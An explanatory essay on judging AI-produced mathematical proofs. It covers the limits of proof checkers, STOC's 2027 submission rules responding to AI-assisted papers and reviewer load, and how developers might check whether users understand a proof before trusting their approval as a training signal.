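In mathematics, a proof checker can replace an expert's judgment of whether a formal proof is correct. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because the checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Experts also decide whether a result is interesting and what to ask next, but people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 for this reason. Its *Explaining the New Policies* warns that such authors may be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers.

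These authors use the model for a very hard task, but their use is almost no evidence of how good its work is. A developer that treated submission to a conference as a sign of approval would be training on the opinions of people who may not have been able to judge the work.

The reviewers can judge the papers, but they are short of time. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the public list for STOC 2027 contains 1,665. The programme committee has 99 members. If each paper needed three readers and the committee had no outside help, each member would read about 50 papers, compared with about 24 for 800 submissions.

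STOC's new rules limit each author to five papers, make submissions public under the authors' names, and require a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work and how it goes beyond earlier results. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but people remain responsible for the papers and the decisions. The committee calls the rules an experiment, and acceptance decisions are due in February.

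Before giving extra weight to a user's approval of a proof, a developer could ask the user to explain the main step or say where the argument would fail without one of its assumptions. Users could get a model to write the explanation, so a short conversation would be a better test than a text box. Few users would agree to this after every proof, but the developer needs it only for the small number whose judgment it wants to rely on.
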